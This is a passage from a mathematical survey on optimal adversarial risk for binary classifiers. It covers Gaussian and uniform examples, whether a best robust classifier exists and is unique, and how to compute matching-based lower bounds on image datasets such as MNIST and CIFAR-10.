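Real inputs have many features, some noisier than others, and the norm that limits an attacker does not depend on the noise. Bhagoji and colleagues solve a model with both properties. The classes are equally likely Gaussians with means μ and −μ, which are now vectors. They share a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The attacker may add any perturbation of size at most ε in some norm ‖·‖.

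Their coupling is called "translate and pair in place", and it has two steps:

1. Choose one perturbation z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε. Subtract it from every class 1 input and add it to every class 0 input. The means are now y and −y, where y = μ − z.
2. Pair the mass that the translated classes share, each point with itself, and pair the rest arbitrarily.

Two inputs that meet at the same point started at most 2ε apart, so those pairs cost nothing. Measure the length of y in units of the data's own spread, |y|_Σ = √(yᵀΣ⁻¹y). Two Gaussians with means ±y and covariance Σ share a mass of 2Q(|y|_Σ), so every choice of z shows that R*_ε ≥ Q(|y|_Σ). The strongest bound comes from making the remainder as short as possible:

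minimise |y|_Σ subject to z + y = μ and ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

This splits the mean into a part z that the attacker erases and a remainder y that the classifier must rely on. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. The smallest possible length of y is α. Once ε reaches ‖μ‖, the attacker can erase the whole mean, so α is 0 and guessing is optimal.

For smaller budgets, a linear classifier matches the bound. Let it answer 1 when wᵀx is positive, with w = Σ⁻¹y for the best y. The attacker's strongest move against class 1 is the perturbation that lowers wᵀx the most, and that perturbation is −z. If some other permitted z′ gave a larger wᵀz′ than wᵀz, then nudging z towards z′ would shorten the remainder, and y would not have been the shortest. After the attack, the average of wᵀx over class 1 is

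wᵀμ − wᵀz = wᵀy = yᵀΣ⁻¹y = α²,

and its standard deviation is √(wᵀΣw) = α. The classifier errs when this quantity falls below zero, which happens with probability Q(α). Class 0 is the mirror image. The linear classifier has risk Q(α), the coupling proves that no classifier has less, and so a linear rule is the best of all classifiers, including nonlinear ones.

### Useful features that do not survive

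The program is easiest to solve when the features are independent with variance 1 and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε, because each feature is then a separate problem. The attacker shrinks each feature's mean toward zero by ε, or to zero if its magnitude is less than ε.

Let μ = (2, 0.5) and ε = 0.5. The erased part is z = (0.5, 0.5), the remainder is y = (1.5, 0), and the lowest achievable error under attack is Q(1.5) = 6.7%. The best robust classifier uses only the first feature. The ordinary Bayes classifier uses w = μ, which gives some weight to the second feature, and its error under attack is 7.3%. Without an attacker, the Bayes classifier has the lower error, 1.96% compared with 2.28% for the robust one.

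The second feature is informative, since a classifier using it alone would be right 69% of the time. But an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can cancel its mean completely, and any weight on it lets the attacker shift the classifier's score. Bhagoji and colleagues call such features non-robust and trace them to a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the geometry of the data.

Two features make the effect look trivial, but it becomes large when many weak features add up. Suppose one feature has mean 1.5 and a hundred others have mean 0.2 each, again with independent noise of variance 1:

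| Budget ε | Best achievable error under attack | Bayes classifier's error under attack | Error of the best robust classifier without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 4.3% | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 9.7% | 21.8% | 6.7% |
| 0.3 | 11.5% | 53.2% | 6.7% |

At ε = 0.2 the weak features become useless to a robust classifier, although together they carry more information than the strong one. Dropping them multiplies the error on unattacked inputs by more than ten, but keeping them gives a higher error under attack. The length α falls from 2.5 to 1.72, 1.3 and 1.2 as the budget rises in steps of 0.1. Each drop is smaller than the last because a larger budget does no further harm to a feature the attacker has already erased.

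There is no such trade-off when the attacker's norm ‖·‖ is the same as the noise norm |·|_Σ, as with an ℓ2 attacker and equal noise in all directions. The attacker then does best by pushing straight along μ, α equals |μ|_Σ − ε, and the same classifier is optimal at every budget until no classifier can beat guessing.

An ℓ2 attacker can still cause a trade-off if some features are less noisy than others. For that case the best weights have the form

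w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, with τ chosen so that τ‖w‖₂ = ε,

as stated by Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*. It follows from the split of the mean, because the strongest ℓ2 perturbation points along w, so that z = τw, while y = Σw. The best robust classifier is thus the Bayes classifier for data with extra noise of variance τ in every feature.

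Suppose one feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. They are equally informative, but the Bayes classifier gives the second ten times the weight of the first because its signal is smaller. At ε = 0.3, τ is about 0.13, and the best robust classifier gives the second feature only 0.8 times the weight of the first. Its error under attack is 3.8%, compared with 24.3% for the Bayes classifier, but its error without attack is 1.6%, compared with 0.2%.

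*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) separates two ways that robustness reduces accuracy in Gaussian models. One is an inherent loss that affects all classes, and the other comes from unequal class sizes and widens the accuracy gap between classes. The example with a hundred weak signals shows only the first, since both classes lose equally, and the example with the threshold at 1.39 shows the second. Neither loss comes from too little data or poor training, because the classifiers are derived from the exact distributions. These results do not determine the size of the trade-off for photographs, which may not resemble two Gaussians with a shared covariance.

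### Gaussians of unequal spread

When two classes have the same mean but different spreads, no single threshold separates them well. Suppose both classes are normal with mean 0 and equally likely, and the wide class has standard deviation 2 and the narrow class 1. With no attacker, the best rule is to predict "narrow" between −m and m and "wide" outside, where m = 1.36 and the two densities are equal at ±m. The Bayes risk is 33.9%.

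Now let ε be 0.2. The attacker can pull wide inputs into the interval from as far out as m + ε, and push narrow inputs out of it from as far in as m − ε. Moving the boundary slightly outwards therefore loses wide inputs near m + ε and saves narrow inputs near m − ε. At m = 1.36 the wide density at 1.56 is 0.147 and the narrow density at 1.16 is 0.204, so it pays to move. The gain stops when

f(m + ε) = g(m − ε),

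where f is the wide density and g the narrow one. The solution is m = 1.72, and the risk there is 39.6%. With the old boundary it would have been 40.5%. The new boundary also raises the error without attack from 33.9% to 34.8%.

To prove that no cleverer set does better, one needs a coupling with the same value. A single shift will not do, because the wide class sticks out on both sides. Pydi and Jog cut each class into five pieces, two tails, two flanks and a centre, and pair each piece with its counterpart. At ε = 0.2 the pieces meet at the following points, with the masses given for one tail and one flank:

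| Piece | Wide class | Narrow class | Mass paired free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | beyond 1.92, mass 0.169 | beyond 1.52, mass 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Flank | 0.575 to 1.92, mass 0.218 | 0.575 to 1.52, mass 0.218 | 0.218 |
| Centre | −0.575 to 0.575, mass 0.226 | −0.575 to 0.575, mass 0.435 | 0.226 |

In the tails, every narrow point moves outwards by 2ε = 0.4 and lands where the wide class has at least as much mass. The inner edge of the flanks, 0.575, is chosen so that the two classes have equal mass there, and pairing their points in order moves none of them by more than 0.4. In the centre the wide density is lower, so all of the wide mass can stay where it is. In total, 0.79 of the mass is matched at zero cost. The remaining 0.21 of wide mass, far out in the tails, has to pair with the remaining 0.21 of narrow mass, near zero, at full cost. D_ε is therefore at most 0.209, and the classifier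 with boundaries at ±1.72 shows that it is at least 0.209.

In this example the risk stays below 50% for any budget, because pairing the two classes in order matches a wide input x with the narrow input x/2, and the distance between them grows without limit in the tails. At ε = 1 the best classifier still labels inputs beyond ±3.57 as wide, but its risk is 49.4%, barely better than guessing. The same construction works for two Gaussians that differ in both mean and spread, except that the two boundaries are no longer symmetric and each has its own equation.

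### Following the boundary

García Trillos and Murray differentiate the equation for the boundary with respect to the budget ε, which gives the speed at which the boundary moves. A standard differential equation solver can then follow the boundary from the Bayes classifier without any optimization. The paper uses Pydi and Jog's theorem to show that, for two Gaussians and small budgets, this path stays globally optimal. In the example with spreads 2 and 1, the boundary starts at a speed of 5/3, so it initially moves faster than the budget grows.

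Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, finds that the best robust boundary often lies within ε of the Bayes boundary, and proves this when the classes never overlap and when their combined distribution is uniform over an interval.

Frank also gives a method for a line that needs no coupling. Suppose a classifier answers 1 between a and b and 0 on either side, and let p1 and p0 be the class densities multiplied by the class probabilities. If the densities are continuous where it matters, the best a and b satisfy

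p1(a + ε) = p0(a − ε) and p0(b + ε) = p1(b − ε).

One lists all solutions, forms every arrangement whose intervals and gaps are longer than 2ε, including the two constant classifiers, and compares their risks. Frank shows that when both classes have densities, at least one of these candidates is a best classifier.

The comparison is necessary because the equations also hold at bad boundaries. For the Gaussians with means −1 and 1, the midpoint satisfies the first equation at every budget, but it is the best threshold when ε < 1 and the worst when ε > 1.

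### Uniform and triangular classes

Coupling also works for densities that jump, where the boundary equations do not apply. Suppose one class is uniform on an interval I and the other is uniform on a longer interval J. The best robust classifier assigns every point within ε of I to the first class. Under attack, it makes no errors on that class but misclassifies the part of J within 2ε of I. If I runs from −1 to 1, J from −3 to 3 and ε is 0.5, that part runs from −2 to 2, which is two thirds of J. R*_ε is half of this, or 33%. The Bayes classifier, which assigns only I to the first class, has a risk of 50% under the same attack.

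Pydi and Jog's theorem for this case omits the factor of one half and gives the risk as the whole share of J. That must be a mistake, since it would make the best risk here 67%, which is worse than guessing. Their proof gives D_ε as 1 minus the share, so the risk is half the share.

The boundary equations also apply to triangular densities, which rise in a straight line to a peak and then fall in a straight line. Two triangles centred at 0 with half-widths of 1 and 2 have their Bayes boundary at ±0.67 and a Bayes risk of 33%. At ε = 0.2 the boundary moves to ±1, the edges of the narrower triangle, and the risk rises to 44%.

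## Does a best robust classifier always exist, and is there only one?

R*_ε is an infimum, so there are classifiers with adversarial risk arbitrarily close to it, but there may be none that attains it. A classifier that attains R*_ε is called an adversarial Bayes classifier. Without an attacker, the Bayes classifier attains the infimum of the standard risk, but under attack no point-by-point rule gives a minimizer, so existence needs a proof. The first step is to deal with classifiers whose adversarial risk is undefined.

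### Classifiers without a risk

Suppose the inputs are points in the plane, the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε, and class 0 is spread evenly along a horizontal segment of length 1. Let V be a subset of the unit interval with no well-defined length, which exists by the axiom of choice. Let the classifier answer 1 on a copy of V placed exactly ε below the segment, and 0 everywhere else. The attacker can reach the copy only by moving a point straight down, so an attack succeeds exactly when the point ε below belongs to the copy. The error on class 0 under attack would be the length of V, so it is undefined, even though the classifier makes no errors on class 0 without an attacker.

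One can rule out V by allowing only Borel sets, the sets obtainable from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. This only partly solves the problem, because the expansion of a Borel set is a union of balls, usually uncountably many, and may not be Borel. On a line the expansion is always Borel, because a union of intervals of length 2ε breaks up into countably many separate intervals, whose union is Borel.

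The usual remedy is to assign probabilities to more sets. Pydi and Jog prove that the expansion of a Borel set is analytic, meaning it is a continuous image of a Borel set. Analytic sets have a well-defined probability under every distribution, provided every subset of a zero-probability set also counts as having probability zero. Sets with this property are called universally measurable. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, show that in ordinary d-dimensional space the expansion of a universally measurable set is universally measurable, so one can expand and contract a region repeatedly and the result stays universally measurable.

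Pydi and Jog also state that in d-dimensional space the risk is well defined for every Lebesgue measurable region, whatever the class distributions. The copy of V is a counterexample, since it has zero area and is therefore Lebesgue measurable. The statement holds when both classes have densities. Only points at distance exactly ε from a region are in doubt, and near any such point, at every small scale, there is a ball slightly closer to the region that contains none of them. A set with this property has zero volume, so a class with a density gives it zero probability.

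### Versions of the attacker

Researchers have also avoided the problem by redefining the attacker. In 2019 Pydi and Jog used Markov kernels, which assign to each input a probability distribution over its destinations, so that the attacker moves inputs at random and always in a measurable way. They proved that this attacker does exactly as much damage as one who replaces each class by any distribution within W_∞ distance ε of it. Their later paper compares several versions with the worst case over a closed ball:

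| What the attacker may do | Same risk as the worst case over a closed ball? |
|---|---|
| Move inputs by a fixed measurable rule | Yes, for every Borel region |
| Move inputs at random, by a Markov kernel | Yes, for every Borel region |
| Replace each class by a distribution within W_∞ distance ε | Yes, for every Borel region |
| Succeed on any input whose distance from the wrong region is at most ε, even if no point of that region is within reach | Only in some cases, such as when both classes have densities |

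The last version is called a closed expansion. If a classifier outputs 1 on the interval (0, 1], an attacker who starts at −ε can reach 0 but no point in the interval. Under the closed expansion, −ε still counts as an error. The expansion is always a closed set, so its probability is always defined.

Random moves do not help the attacker against a known classifier, because one wrong answer within reach is enough.

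These choices do not affect R*_ε in the norms used for images. The first three versions agree for every Borel region, so they have the same infimum. The closed expansion can raise the risk of a particular classifier but not the infimum, because leaving a slightly wider margin around the protected points makes the difference as small as one likes. Frank shows that universally measurable regions and Borel regions also give the same infimum.

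Measurability is not a problem with open balls, where the attacker must move each input by strictly less than ε, because a union of open balls is open. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) use open balls partly for this reason in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*. Switching from closed to open balls can change R*_ε when the data sit on isolated points. In the gauge example at ε = 0.5, R*_ε is 25% under closed balls but stays at 10% under open ones, because no part can then reach a reading of 0.5. Since R*_ε never falls as the budget grows, it can jump at only countably many budgets, and the two definitions agree at all others.

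A more drastic change is to restrict the attacker to inputs that the data distribution can produce. Bungert and colleagues give an example with class 0 at −1, class 1 at 1 and a budget between 1 and 2. The true R*_ε is 50%, because the attacker can move both points to 0. The restricted attacker cannot move either point, so a threshold at 0 makes no errors.

### Why the minimum is attained

A sequence of classifiers whose risk approaches the lowest possible value need not converge to a classifier. Suppose the two classes have the same distribution, and the n-th classifier answers 1 on alternate stripes of width 2⁻ⁿ and 0 on the others. Each of these classifiers has the lowest possible ordinary risk. But as n grows, the label at almost every point keeps switching, and the only sensible limit is an answer of "half 0, half 1" everywhere, which no hard classifier gives.

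An attacker makes such sequences harmless. Once the stripes are narrower than ε, the attacker can reach both labels from every point and the risk is 100%, so the sequence cannot approach R*_ε. Awasthi and colleagues turn this into a proof:

1. Take regions A₁, A₂, … whose adversarial risks approach R*_ε.
2. Expand each region by ε. The expansions are unions of balls of radius ε, so they have no isolated specks or fine dust. Some subsequence of them converges everywhere except on a set of zero volume. If one class has a density, that set does not affect its error.
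3. Let A be the set of points that belong to infinitely many regions of the subsequence. Expanding A gives no more than the points that belong to infinitely many of the expansions, and a similar containment holds for the complement. The risk of A is therefore at most the limit of the risks, which is R*_ε.

The theorem covers closed balls in any norm. The version published in 2021 omitted the density assumption and contained two other errors, which the extended version corrects.

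Other existence theorems make different assumptions:

| Source | Space | Attack | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagoji and colleagues | any complete separable metric space | closed, non-empty sets of reachable inputs that do not suddenly grow | any two, equally likely |
| Awasthi and colleagues | d-dimensional, any norm | closed balls | at least one has a density |
| Pydi and Jog | d-dimensional, any norm | closed balls | any two |
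| Bungert and colleagues | metric spaces that meet some technical conditions | open balls | any two, including finite datasets |

Bhagoji and colleagues construct the classifier by projecting measurable sets. Projections of Borel sets are analytic, so "measurable" in their theorem has to mean universally measurable.

In general spaces with midpoints, Pydi and Jog guarantee classifiers arbitrarily close to the optimum, but not a best one. This does not contradict the theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues, because balls in an infinite-dimensional space violate its condition about sudden growth. In finite dimensions, any open set that contains a closed ball also contains every slightly shifted copy of it. In infinite dimensions, the edge of the open set can come closer and closer to the ball in infinitely many directions, so even a tiny shift can move part of the ball outside the set. Images have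 finitely many pixels, so for them a best robust classifier always exists.

Less is known about attacks that do not add a bounded perturbation. Awasthi and colleagues prove that a best robust classifier exists for a simplified attack that replaces characters in a text, but leave the question open for attacks that rotate the input or rescale each of its coordinates.

### Risk as error plus perimeter

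Bungert and colleagues split the adversarial risk of a region A, on which the classifier answers 1, into two parts:

R_ε(A) = R_0(A) + ε · Per_ε(A)

Per_ε(A) = (1/ε) · [ w0 · p0(points outside A within ε of A) + w1 · p1(points inside A within ε of its complement) ]

Here w0 and w1 are the probabilities of the classes. The proof is short. The attacker gains nothing on inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, so the extra errors come from correctly classified inputs within ε of the boundary. Those are class 0 inputs just outside A and class 1 inputs just inside it.

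In the plane, a strip of width ε along a curve has an area of about ε times the curve's length. Dividing the area by ε gives approximately the length, which is why the second term is called a perimeter. It weights each stretch of the boundary by the amount of data nearby, and it is nonlocal because it depends on all the data within ε of the boundary. For the Gaussians with means −1 and 1, a budget of 0.5 raises the risk of the threshold at 0 from 15.9% to 30.9%. This 15.0-point increase is 0.5 times a perimeter of 0.30. As ε shrinks, the perimeter approaches 0.24, the density of the data at the threshold.

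The best robust classifier therefore balances accuracy against keeping its boundary short and away from dense data. Image processing uses minimization problems of this form, in which the perimeter term removes noise from a picture while keeping its edges.

The perimeter is also submodular, which means that

Per_ε(A ∪ B) + Per_ε(A ∩ B) ≤ Per_ε(A) + Per_ε(B).

The ordinary risk satisfies the same relation with equality. If A and B are both best regions, the risks of their union and intersection add up to at most 2R*_ε, so each risk equals R*_ε. Bungert and colleagues use this to show that there is a smallest best region, contained in all the others, and a largest one that contains them all.

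### How smooth the boundary is

Contracting a classifier's class 1 region by ε and then expanding it by ε removes every part too thin to hold a ball of radius ε. Awasthi and colleagues show that this never raises the adversarial risk. The new region has the same contraction as the old one, so the classifier is still correct under attack on the same class 1 inputs. Its expansion is no larger, so errors on class 0 cannot increase. Some best region is therefore a union of balls of radius ε, and another has a complement that is such a union. These classifiers are still not robust at every point, because any classifier that uses both labels has points within ε of its boundary.

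For ℓ2 attackers, Bungert and colleagues prove that at every positive budget some best region has a boundary that is locally the graph of a C^{1,1/3} function. Such a boundary has a tangent everywhere, and over a short distance t the tangent's slope changes by at most a constant times t^{1/3}. The result holds without densities, including for finite datasets and jagged Bayes boundaries. They do not claim that the exponent 1/3 is the best possible, but they do not expect an exponent above 1 in general. For other norms, the appropriate notion of smoothness changes because the balls may have corners.

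If the two classes are equally likely throughout a region, the boundary of a Bayes classifier can lie anywhere in that region, so many classifiers are equally accurate. Under suitable conditions, *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that as the adversary's budget ε goes to 0, the best robust classifiers converge to a Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter.

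Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, study a modified form of adversarial training that updates the classifier in small steps. They prove that, as the adversarial budget shrinks to zero, the decision boundary follows a weighted mean curvature flow. Under plain mean curvature flow, each piece of a boundary moves at a speed proportional to its curvature, so bumps flatten out, a circle shrinks and a straight line stays put. They suggest that adversarial training may work partly because it shortens the decision boundary locally. Their proof covers only the modified scheme and does not account for the limits that a neural network adds.

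### When two classifiers count as the same

Without an attacker, two classifiers are equivalent if they differ only on a set of probability zero, and the Bayes classifier is unique up to this equivalence if ties between the classes have probability zero. The equivalence fails under attack. If the data are real numbers with a density, a classifier that answers 1 on the rational numbers and 0 elsewhere agrees with the constant classifier 0 with probability one. But an attacker can move any point to a nearby rational number, so the first classifier errs on all of class 0.

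Frank proposes another definition of uniqueness. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers with regions A and B are equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel set that contains A ∩ B and lies inside A ∪ B is also the region of an adversarial Bayes classifier. The points on which the two classifiers disagree can then take either label, in any combination, without changing the adversarial risk. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

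For example, let class 0 have density 1/5 between −1/4 and 1/4, and class 1 have density 3/5 on the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. Class 0 makes up 10% of the data. For budgets ε from 1/8 to 1/4, always answering 1 is optimal, with a risk of 10%. Labelling any part of the interval from −1/4 + ε to 1/4 − ε as 0 gives the same risk, because the attacker cannot move any class 1 input into that interval and it is too short to protect more than a single point of class 0. All these classifiers are equivalent, and the best one is unique up to degeneracy.

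The best robust classifiers still differ in accuracy when there is no attacker. At ε = 1/8, always answering 1 has an error of 10%, while labelling the whole middle interval 0 reduces it to 5%. (Frank's formula gives a difference of 20 percentage points here, which cannot be right because class 0 holds only 10% of the data.) Choosing well among these classifiers can therefore recover some accuracy without reducing robustness.

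When the classes have densities, the best classifier is unique up to degeneracy if and only if all the best classifiers have the same error on class 0 under attack. An equivalent condition is that, when the attacker moves first, some optimal attack leaves the altered classes tied only on a set of probability zero. This is the usual condition for a unique Bayes classifier, applied to the altered data.

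Without densities, this notion of equivalence can fail to be transitive. Suppose the two classes are equally likely, with class 0 at −ε and class 1 at ε, so that both can reach 0 and R*_ε is 50%. Predicting class 1 on "above 0", "0 and above" or "everything" is optimal in each case. The region "0 and above" is equivalent to each of the other two, but "above 0" and "everything" are not equivalent to each other, because adding only the point −ε to "above 0" gives a set between them on which the attacker can always cause an error.

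### Counting the best classifiers on a line

Frank proves that on a line, if the classes have densities, every best region is equivalent to one whose intervals and gaps are all longer than 2ε. If the densities are also continuous, we can therefore find every best classifier, up to equivalence, by solving the boundary equations and comparing the risks of the candidates. At a left endpoint a, the equation is p1(a + ε) = p0(a − ε). If the densities are differentiable, they must also satisfy p1′(a + ε) ≥ p0′(a − ε), which rules out local maxima of the risk.

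For two equally likely Gaussians with equal variance, the slope condition rules out the midpoint threshold with reversed labels, leaving the usual midpoint threshold and the two constant classifiers as candidates. The threshold is the only best classifier when ε is less than half the distance between the means. At exactly half, all three tie. For any larger ε, the two constant classifiers tie and are not equivalent, so the best classifier is not unique.

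This failure comes from the equal class sizes. When one class is more common, the constant classifiers no longer tie, and in Frank's examples uniqueness often fails at only a few budgets. One example has p0 = (1 + x)/6 and p1 = (1 − x)/3 between −1 and 1, so class 1 is twice as common. The best classifier is a threshold when ε is below about 0.22 and the constant answer 1 when ε is above that. Both are best only at the changeover. For two Gaussians with the same mean and different spreads, Frank finds a unique best classifier at every budget if the narrower class has the higher peak.

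Uniqueness without an attacker does not guarantee uniqueness with one. Let the data be uniform between −1 and 1, with a probability of class 1 of 1/4 up to 0 and 3/4 above 0. The Bayes classifier is the threshold at 0, with no ties, and its risk is 25%. Now consider a threshold at y under attack, with y anywhere from −ε to ε. Moving it slightly to the right loses class 1 inputs near y + ε and saves class 0 inputs near y − ε. Both have density 3/8, so the risk does not change:

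R_ε = 1/4 + 3ε/4 for every y from −ε to ε.

All these thresholds are optimal up to ε = 1/3, and from there on the two constant classifiers are both optimal. The best robust classifier is therefore not unique at any positive budget. At ε = 0.2, every threshold from −0.2 to 0.2 has an adversarial risk of 40%, but their error without attack differs, rising from 25% at 0 to 30% at either end.

The example depends on an exact balance. If the probability of class 1 above 0 is 0.8 instead of 3/4, moving the threshold left lowers the adversarial risk until the threshold reaches −ε, and the best classifier is unique for budgets below 1/3.

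Frank also shows that if the data fill an interval and neither class is ever certain, the number of separate pieces in the best region cannot grow as the budget increases. When the best robust region and the Bayes region both consist of M intervals and the robust boundary stays within ε of the Bayes boundary, robustness adds at most 4εMK to the ordinary error, where K is the largest value of the densities.

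Uniqueness matters in practice. Frank (2024) shows in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that adversarial training with a convex loss is guaranteed to lead to a best classifier only when that classifier is unique up to degeneracy. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses the same condition to bound how quickly the error falls as the loss decreases.

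### More than one dimension

Much less is known in higher dimensions. If the classes have densities, every best region is still equivalent to a union of ε-balls and also to a region whose complement is a union of ε-balls, but these may be two different regions. Frank points to a distribution for which no best region has a boundary with a ball touching it from each side at every point. The one-dimensional method does not carry over because it moves an endpoint slightly and differentiates the risk, which requires room on both sides. Frank leaves open a general way to find all the best classifiers and a general condition for uniqueness.

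*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) limits how far apart the best robust classifiers can be. It considers densities that cross cleanly at the Bayes boundary, so that the Bayes classifier is unique and remains so under small changes. If the boundary is also smooth in a sense that fits the attacker's norm, every best robust classifier lies within a constant times ε of the Bayes classifier, and any two of them lie within twice that distance of each other. Ties are still possible, as in the uniform example, where the best thresholds fill a band of width 2ε, but the band must shrink as ε does.

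Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for the optimal attack rather than the classifier. Their result holds even with many classes, in a model where each class has a density and the attacker incurs a transport cost for moving mass. The proof shows that the attacker's objective is strictly convex. The objective is not strictly convex under a hard budget, because the attacker can move inputs that don't conflict with any other class by any amount up to ε without changing the risk. Even in Kim and Kwon's model, the optimal way to group the mass of the different classes may not be unique.

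## How is the bound computed for two classes of real images?

Nobody knows the densities of photographs of cats or of handwritten sevens, so the boundary equations and hand-built couplings that solve Gaussian classes can't be used. Researchers instead treat a finite dataset as the whole distribution, with equal probability on every image, and compute the optimal adversarial risk of that distribution exactly. The result is the sample bound. The computation is the same as for the six points on a line, but with thousands of points that each have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

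### From images to a matching

1. Take n images of each class.
2. Compute the distance, in the attacker's norm, between every image of the first class and every image of the second. This gives a table of n² distances.
3. Choose a budget ε and mark every pair at most 2ε apart. The marked pairs are the conflicts.
4. Find the largest matching among the conflicts. Let m be its size.
5. The bound is m/(2n).

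Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) treat step 4 as an assignment problem. They use the Python library SciPy to pair every image of one class with a different image of the other at the lowest total transport cost. Pydi and Jog also reduce the problem to an assignment.

The conflict graph can also be treated as a network of pipes. A source feeds each image of the first class, the conflicts carry the flow to the second class, and each image there drains into a sink. If the pipe connecting each image to the source or sink has a capacity equal to that image's probability, the largest possible flow is exactly R*_ε. This version also covers classes of unequal size. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, solve such flow problems with SciPy's implementation of the Edmonds–Karp algorithm.

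The bound requires the largest matching, and pairing images greedily may not find it. In the six-point example, class A is at 0, 1 and 4, class B is at 0.5, 3.2 and 6, and the budget is 1.1. A greedy method might pair 1 with 0.5 and 4 with 3.2, then stop at two pairs because the remaining points, 0 and 6, do not conflict. The largest matching has three pairs. It can be found by following a chain from the unpaired point 0, alternating between conflicts and existing pairs. Point 0 conflicts with 0.5, which is paired with 1. Point 1 conflicts with 3.2, which is paired with 4, and 4 conflicts with 6, which is unpaired. Re-pairing along this chain matches 0 with 0.5, 1 with 3.2 and 4 with 6. Edmonds–Karp repeats this search, always using the shortest chain, until no chain is left. A greedy matching always has at least half as many pairs as the largest one, but here it would give a bound of 1/3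 when the true value is 1/2.

Dohmatob describes the same method and traces it to the "perturbed variation", a distance between samples that Harel and Mannor proposed in 2015 for statistical tests. His algorithm estimates the transport cost as the average, over the two classes, of the fraction of images left unpaired. This is correct when the classes have equally many images but can fail otherwise. For example, if one class has a single image that conflicts with one of the other class's two images, the algorithm gives a transport cost of 1/4 and hence a bound of 37.5%. With equally likely classes, a classifier that misclassifies only the conflicting image of the larger class errs 25% of the time, so 37.5% cannot be a lower bound. The flow version gives a bound of 25%.

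### What the computation costs

With 5,000 images per class, there are 25 million pairs. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so computing the table of distances takes about 77 billion subtractions, which a graphics processor can do quickly. MNIST images have 784 numbers each, so their table takes about 20 billion. At four bytes per distance, the table fills 100 megabytes. The distances do not depend on the budget, so the same table can be used for the whole curve of R*_ε against ε. Each new budget requires only 25 million comparisons and a new matching.

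The matching takes the most time in the worst case. A general assignment solver's running time can grow with the cube of n, which is about 125 billion steps for 5,000 images per class. Methods that use only the conflicts are faster. Dohmatob gives a running time proportional to k·n·√n for equal classes, where k is the average number of conflicts per image. Even if every pair conflicted, that would be about 1.8 billion steps. At small budgets there are few conflicts, so the matching takes almost no time. Bhagoji and colleagues' 2021 algorithm solves a series of flow problems to find the lowest cross-entropy loss, and it finishes in tens of seconds on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

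### What the number binds

Suppose the largest matching among 5,000 images per class has 1,000 pairs. Every classifier then makes at least 1,000 errors on those 10,000 images under attack, a rate of 10%, because no single answer is right for both members of a pair. This holds for any architecture, even if the classifier has memorized the images or been trained on all ten classes.

Anyone can check this bound without trusting the software that produced it, by confirming that the two images in each of the 1,000 listed pairs are within 2ε of each other and that no image appears twice. Likewise, a list of 1,000 images that includes at least one from every conflicting pair proves that the bound cannot be higher.

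The bound is also useful for testing attacks. If a network's measured error under an attack on these same images is below the bound, the attack is too weak, because the network's true adversarial risk cannot be that low.

The guarantee covers only the images in the table. The 2019 and 2021 papers use training images, so the bound is a lower limit on a network's training error under attack. This does not establish whether the bound also applies to new images of the same classes.

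### Where the bound leaves zero

All three studies use pairs of classes that their authors describe as representative. The classes are numbered from 0, so in CIFAR-10 classes 3, 5 and 7 are cats, dogs and horses, and in Fashion-MNIST they are dresses, sandals and sneakers. Pydi and Jog compare classes 3 and 5 and add SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They draw 5,000 random images per class from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class.

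| Dataset and classes | Images per class | Norm | Budget at which the bound leaves zero | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 and 7 | 2,000 | ℓ∞ | about 0.5 | Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 and 7 | 2,000 | ℓ∞ | about 0.5 | Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 and 7 | 2,000 | ℓ∞ | about 0.2 | Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 and 5 | up to 5,000 | ℓ∞ | above 40/255 (0.157) | Pydi and Jog |
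| MNIST, 3 and 7 | 5,000 | ℓ2 | about 3.0 | Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 and 7 | 5,000 | ℓ2 | about 4.0 | Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021 |

The 2021 paper gives its thresholds for cross-entropy loss. They also apply to the error rate, because both bounds are zero until the first conflict appears and positive afterwards.

These thresholds depend heavily on the choice of classes. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) lists the smallest distances between classes in subsets of 10,000 images. In Fashion-MNIST, the two closest images from different classes are 0.36 apart in ℓ∞, so some pair of classes has a conflict at a budget of 0.18. The bound for dresses against sneakers stays near zero until a budget of about 0.5 because the two look so different. In MNIST, the closest images of different digits are 3.03 apart in ℓ2, so the first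 conflict occurs at about 1.5, half the threshold for 3 against 7.

Bhagoji and colleagues found in 2021 that the bound also rises as they add images. Adding images can't increase the distance between the closest cross-class pair, and going from 2,000 to 5,000 images per class multiplies the number of cross-class pairs by 6.25.

A threshold read from a curve is also imprecise. With 5,000 images per class, the first conflict raises the bound from 0 to 0.01%, which is too small to see on a plot that runs up to 50%. A budget of "about 3.0" is roughly where the curve visibly leaves the axis, so the first conflict may occur at a smaller budget.

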